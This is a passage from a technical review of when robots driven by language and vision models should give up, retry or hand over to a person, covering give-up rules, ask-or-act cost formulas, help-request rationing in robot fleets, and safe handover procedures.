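It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models. Astra and Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex, while Opus and GLM ran in Claude Code, and the instructions built into these programs could affect when an agent stops. Wang and colleagues evaluated each combination of model and software as one system.

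### A written rule for giving up

An engineer can also write down when the model may quit. *Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a real two-armed robot. The model makes up to 100 decisions per trial, one at a time. Each time, it can move the robot, declare the task done, or declare that it is giving up.

Their prompt lets the model give up only if the task is truly impossible in the current trial. The evidence must be either an observation or a result from the robot's safety checks showing that the rest of the task can't be done safely, or several substantially different attempts that failed in the same way, with no safe, untried approach left. A missed grasp, a poor view, uncertainty and "elapsed effort" are not enough. A separate instruction requires the model to change something after each failure.

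The rule is sensible because five failures with five different approaches suggest that the task is impossible, while five with the same approach may show only that the approach is wrong. To apply the rule, the model needs a record of what it has tried, which most policies lack.

The rule's weakness is that it doesn't weigh an idea's chance of success against the time it takes. The model has to continue as long as one safe idea is left, even if that idea has a 2% chance of working and takes ten minutes. A capable model can nearly always generate another idea, so the limit of 100 decisions may end more trials than the rule does.

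The other difficulty is knowing when no approach remains. In a preliminary test, Astra had to fold a towel after seeing selected frames from a video of a person doing it. It grasped the near corners, retried the fold and eventually gave up, although it had not tried every approach. After seeing a video that included recovery from mistakes, it checked its grip and pulled the towel closer, which it had not done before.

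The full system, which also kept lessons from earlier attempts, succeeded in 23 of 36 trials across 12 tasks. Astra succeeded in 19 trials with only a history of its actions, and in two without that history. Zeng and colleagues did not test the robot without the give-up rule or report how often it gave up, so these results don't show whether the rule works.

### Quitting too early or too late

A fair test of a give-up criterion would mix feasible and impossible tasks, let the robot try each one repeatedly, and count how often it quits a feasible task or persists with an impossible one. None of these studies does that. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* contains only instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, so it can't measure unnecessary refusals. Every puzzle in *RoboARC* is solvable, so it can't show how long an agent would keep trying an impossible one.

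The harm from the two errors is easier to estimate. If the robot quits a feasible task, someone or something has to make the effort to get it done another way, but only once. Persisting with an impossible task wastes another attempt each time, and the attempts can continue indefinitely unless a budget limits them.

Quitting too early is the worse error when attempts are quick and harmless and help is far away. Suppose the SO-101 is working overnight, has nothing else to do, and nobody will be back for eight hours. At 53 seconds per attempt, quitting wrongly wastes enough time for about 540 attempts, so another try is worthwhile even at a 0.2% chance of success. In the earlier example, where 20% of tasks are impossible and each attempt at a feasible one succeeds 60% of the time, the robot should then stop after eight failures instead of three. The limit rises by only five, even with so much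 time at stake, because each failure is strong evidence that the task is impossible.

When an attempt can break something, persisting is the worse error. In the same example, suppose that asking for help carries the same penalty as five attempts, and that each attempt has a 30% chance of breaking an object, which adds a penalty equal to ten attempts. The average penalty for an attempt is then four times as high, so the robot would need an 80% chance of success to justify trying. Its chance on the first attempt is only 48%, so it should not start.

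Quitting also does little harm if the robot can put the object aside and work on the next one. A warehouse robot with a full bin of other items can use a give-up criterion that is often wrong, as long as it records which items it skipped.

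## When should the robot hand over to a person?

Someone still has to deal with any item the robot skips, and a robot that has wedged a plug or pushed a part out of reach may be unable to work until help arrives. But each call for help interrupts a person, so a robot that calls after every failure may waste more time than it saves. When to hand over depends on how likely the robot is to fix the problem itself and how much harm a wrong fix would do.

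### The cost of a wrong repair

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) quantify this choice. Their robot has just failed and has a guess about the cause, and each possible cause has one prepared repair. The robot can act on its guess or first ask a person what went wrong.

They count costs in retries. A correct repair costs 1 and a question costs 3. A wrong repair costs 10, because the robot has to carry it out, undo it and start over, and it then still needs the correct repair. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the chance that the robot's own guess is right, the average costs are:

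Cost of acting = p·1 + (1 − p)·(10 + 1) = 11 − 10p

Cost of asking = 3 + 0.80·1 + 0.15·(11 − 10p) + 0.05·(10 + 1) = 6 − 1.5p

The 0.15 term covers useless answers, after which the robot has to fall back on its own guess. If the robot guesses right 40% of the time, its average loss is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80%, the loss is 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks, so it should act. The two losses are equal at a p of about 0.59, and the robot should ask when p is below that threshold. The threshold falls as the loss assigned to each question rises, from 0.82 at a loss of 1 to 0.24 at a loss of 6. At a loss of 10, the robot should never ask.

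Squeezing harder and retrying is the right repair when an object slipped because the grip was too weak, but it can do damage when the object slipped because it is slick. To hold a 100 g object, two fingers must each press with about 1 N if the friction coefficient is 0.5, and with about 10 N if it is 0.05. Squeezing a little harder won't hold the slick object, and squeezing ten times harder may crush it. If a wrong repair breaks something, and so is as bad as 50 retries instead of 10, the threshold rises to 0.87.

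The formula covers a single decision, but a failed repair also changes p, which can end a retry loop. Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to a weak grip and 20% each to a heavy object and a slick one. Squeezing harder fixes a weak grip 90% of the time and either of the other problems 10% of the time. The robot is just above the threshold, so it squeezes harder. If the object slips again, the chance of a weak grip falls to 14%, and the other two causes rise to 43% each. Its best guess is now well below the threshold, so it should ask a person.

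### Six models and a scripted person

To find out how well robots can diagnose their failures, Pathak and Krishna simulated thousands of failures with known causes. In the grasp failures, the object slipped because they had weakened the grip, increased the object's weight or reduced its friction. A small classifier given the force and gripper readings identified the right cause 99% of the time. The best classifier using camera images was right 55% of the time, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common cause. The simulation exaggerates the advantage of force and gripper readings over images, because its images omit cues that a real camera might pick up, such as an arm sagging under a heavy load. When the robot failed to find an object, images revealed the cause 91% of the time.

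They then tested six open vision-language models on the same kinds of failure.

| Model | Correct cause of grasp failure, from images | Correct cause, from force data as text | How often it asked, at prices from 1 to 10 | Correct cause after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31% | 29% | 100% | 76% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 31% | 29% | about 89% | 70% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 31% | 46% | 100% | 81% |
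| InternVL3-8B | 31% | 51% | 97%, falling to 77% | no figure |
| Pixtral-12B | 34% | 49% | 100% | no figure |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 31% | 54% | 19–29% | 76% |

With images alone, no model beat 40%, the score for always naming the most common cause in the test set. Four models beat that score after receiving the force data as ten lines of text.

The models were also poor at identifying when they couldn't determine the cause of a failure. Their list of possible answers included "cannot be determined", and moving that option from last place to first cut how often they chose it from 78–100% to 0–6% in three of the six combinations of model and failure type that Pathak and Krishna checked. With the option in first place, Qwen chose whatever came second in 33 of 35 grasp failures. The models' stated confidence was also unreliable. Cosmos-Reason2 reported 100 out of 100 confidence for every grasp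 failure, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined.

Given these models' accuracy, asking is worthwhile up to a penalty of about 5.3. None of the models switched from asking to acting near that value. The paper's abstract says the penalty varies fourfold, but the four penalties range from 1 to 10, a tenfold change.

A single answer raised accuracy to between 70% and 81% in the four models with data. But the "person" was a script that knew the true cause and answered correctly 80% of the time whatever the question, so the models' accuracy mostly reflected the script's. The script also used nearly the same words as the answer options. When Pathak and Krishna rephrased the answers as indirect remarks, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for Qwen and from 77% to 48% for Cosmos3-Nano. It fell by 3 and 6 percentage points for the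 other two models. A robot might avoid this problem by offering the person a few fixed answers to choose from.

Reading the robot's own sensors can work out better than asking a person. With images and force data together, Qwen was right 51% of the time. If reading the sensors carries a penalty of 0.5, the average total penalty is 6.4, compared with 5.5 for asking a person when asking carries a penalty of 3, and 8.5 when it carries a penalty of 6. Pathak and Krishna recommend staging failures before deployment, measuring how often the model diagnoses them correctly, and basing the handover rule on that figure rather than on the model's confidence.

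### Rationing a person's attention

Earlier researchers limited how often a robot may ask a person for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets an engineer set the share of time steps at which the robot asks, such as 1%. The robot asks when its situation is unfamiliar or when a learned estimate gives it a low chance of success. The program sets the threshold for each condition so that about 1% of the states the robot has already visited would cross it. The conditions for returning control to the robot are stricter than those for asking, so control does not switch back and forth.

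Ten people played a memory card game while using the method to supervise three simulated robots that had to thread a ring over a peg. On average, the robots succeeded 9.2 times per session and interrupted the person 7.9 times, compared with 5.1 successes and 10.0 interruptions with the best earlier method. The robots also succeeded only 5.1 times when people had no card game and watched all three robots, deciding for themselves when to step in. With three robots at once, responding to the method's requests for help therefore worked better than constant watching.

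A threshold based on past states could work badly in a long retry loop, because the longer a robot is stuck, the more of its history consists of stuck states and the less unusual the next one looks.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a method that trains a classifier to estimate whether the current state is reversible, meaning that the robot can undo it by itself. The robot asks for help when the estimated probability falls below 50%. A person then resets the scene and labels the recent states. Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can check the middle of the recording and then keep halving the part that remains. This finds the first irreversible state among 1,000 with about ten labels. In two simulated manipulation tasks, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets during training, or roughly one every 25,000 steps.

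PAINT would not have helped the SO-101 that hovered above its cube, because nothing irreversible had happened. A robot can retry forever without harming the scene.

With many robots, several may need help at once. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, simulated 100 robots that shared ten supervisors. Their program ranks the robots and sends each free supervisor to the highest-ranked one. The best ranking started with robots that could no longer continue, followed by those with an uncertain policy and then those likely to get stuck soon. With this ranking, the robots achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of supervision as with the alternatives. The simulated supervisors were programs that could switch between robots instantly, which people can't do. In a test with four real arms and two people, the advantage was small.

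A VLA has no built-in way to request help, so *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a small network to predict from the VLA's uncertainty when to ask for it. *Assistron* (2026) hands control to a person before any failure, whenever the VLA is about to close or open the gripper near an object. The person does that step with a joystick, and then the VLA resumes. This avoids many failed grasps but takes up a person's time at every grasp and release.

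*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) queues requests for help from real robot arms. A detector compares the current run with the demonstrations and requests help when the two differ too much. The next idle operator takes the oldest request. Meanwhile, the robot moves back to a pose from before things went wrong, and a person restores the scene.

Yu and colleagues report that the detector's accuracy averaged nearly 95% across four tasks, but in a separate comparison it was 80% for hanging a mug on a holder. There, the detector missed 22% of failures and raised an alarm in 18% of successful runs. One false alarm came when the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug but succeeded. A first-come, first-served queue also doesn't account for urgency, so a robot that hasn't let go of an object it is crushing would have to wait behind an idle one.

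A robot can also learn when help is likely to be useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a program to raise an alert when the robot is unlikely to make progress alone and a person's help is likely to work. Twenty people tested it while supervising a four-legged robot exploring outdoors. A fixed rule, which raised an alert when the robot barely moved for 12 seconds or covered no new ground for 10, produced 17.0 alerts per ten-minute session. The learned program produced 10.7, and the robot explored 14% more area. Only 63% of the program's alerts led to help that produced progress, but that was better than the fixed rule's 47%. The robot had no arm, so the study does not show how well the method would detect a stuck grasp.

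### Help in working fleets

Remote help was already common in 2022, when Hoque, Chen and colleagues listed Amazon, Nimble, Plus One, Waymo and Zoox as companies that used it for warehouse robots or self-driving cars. Recent figures from operators are hard to find, especially for factories and homes. The warehouse robotics company Nomagic said in July 2026 that a VLA running in live warehouses had halved the human interventions caused by its robots, according to *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026). This company-reported figure could mean a drop from 20 calls an hour to ten or from two to one, and it excludes interventions with other causes, such as a jammed conveyor.

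Halving the number of requests for help can cut the wait by more than half. Suppose a large fleet makes 20 requests an hour at random times, and one operator takes two minutes on average to handle each, with the usual random variation. The operator is busy two thirds of the time, and a robot waits about four minutes before getting help. At ten requests an hour, the wait falls to about one minute.

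*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes how a person's role can shrink as a policy improves. At first, operators correct the robots' movements. Later, they only mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene, while the shared policy learns from the successful runs. With 96 robots, the success rate on a phone-packaging task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, which still leaves about one failure in 60 attempts. The fleet also had a technical fault every 22 minutes on average, or about one every 35 hours per robot. These figures come from training with staff on hand, so they do not show how often an unattended robot would call for help.

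### Making the robot safe to take over

A robot may wait several minutes for help, and a person may then reach into its workspace. The first step in a handover is to block the policy and any outer program from starting another attempt, even if the arm has already frozen.

The robot should then release the contact force by setting its target position to the hand's current position. Otherwise the arm keeps pressing while it waits, and the operator's first commands to retreat may have no visible effect.

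That reset can go wrong if the arm is carrying something. The gap between the target and the hand produces the force that holds the load up, so moving the target down to the hand would make the arm sink further, by about 6 cm for a 2.5 kg load at the stiffness Gao and colleagues used. The robot should put the object down first if there is a clear place for it. Otherwise, it should keep the upward force and release only the force pressing on the obstacle. Switching off the motors is no safer, because an arm without brakes would fall.

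The arm then needs a pose it can hold for a long time. Pathak and Krishna note that a robot with an unstable object in its gripper may have to reach a safe checkpoint before it asks anything. Often this means backing away by retracing its path, as Yu and colleagues' system does. If the gripper is holding a plug wedged in its socket, pulling back could do damage, so it may be better to open the gripper and leave the plug there.

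The person also needs a record of what the robot has tried. *A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring* offers a simple model, in which each attempt gets an identifier, a time and one of six outcomes (success, empty, slip, weak, stall or timeout). In a test of the outcome labels, the system recognised 43 of 50 empty grasps and wrongly marked five of 50 good grasps as empty, so the record should also include camera images. It should list what the robot changed between attempts and the highest force it reached. Without this information, the person may suggest an approach that has already failed.

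The record also prevents a longer loop that includes the person. Suppose a robot with a limit of three attempts fails all three and calls for help, and the person puts the object back. If the count then returns to zero, the robot can fail three more times and call again, and this can repeat indefinitely. When the robot calls a second time about the same object, it should report that the last reset did not work, so that the person can do the task by hand or set the object aside.

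Finally, the request has to reach someone who is free and able to help. A remote operator can steer the arm but can't pick up a part from the floor. Before the robot resumes, the arm should return to a pose covered by the policy's training data, such as the SO-101's home pose.

### If nobody answers

People may delay or ignore alerts, as Jiang and colleagues point out, and at night nobody may be there to receive them. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues suggest lowering the limit on requests for help at night, when fewer operators are available. This reduces the operators' workload, but a robot that asks less often and otherwise behaves the same will spend more time retrying, so its limit on attempts should be lowered too.

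The safest default is for the robot not to continue until a person replies to its request for help. In PAINT, a simulated robot that has asked for help may move randomly until help comes, which gives the classifier more examples of irreversible states. These movements do no damage in simulation, but a real arm should avoid them because it could break the part or hit the person who comes to help.

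A waiting robot should hold still with little force, repeat its request once, and then ask a second person. If nobody replies within a set time, it can put the object aside, record it as unfinished and start other work. If the object is stuck or the workspace is blocked, the robot should move to a resting pose, if that is safe, and stay there until someone restarts it.

Pathak and Krishna's formula lets the robot act or ask, but not wait. Suppose that only a distant technician is on call, so a question carries a penalty of 10, and the robot's guess is right 32% of the time. The average penalty is then 12.5 for asking and 7.8 for acting, so under the formula, the robot should act even though its guess is usually wrong. If leaving the task until morning carries a penalty of 5, waiting is better than either.
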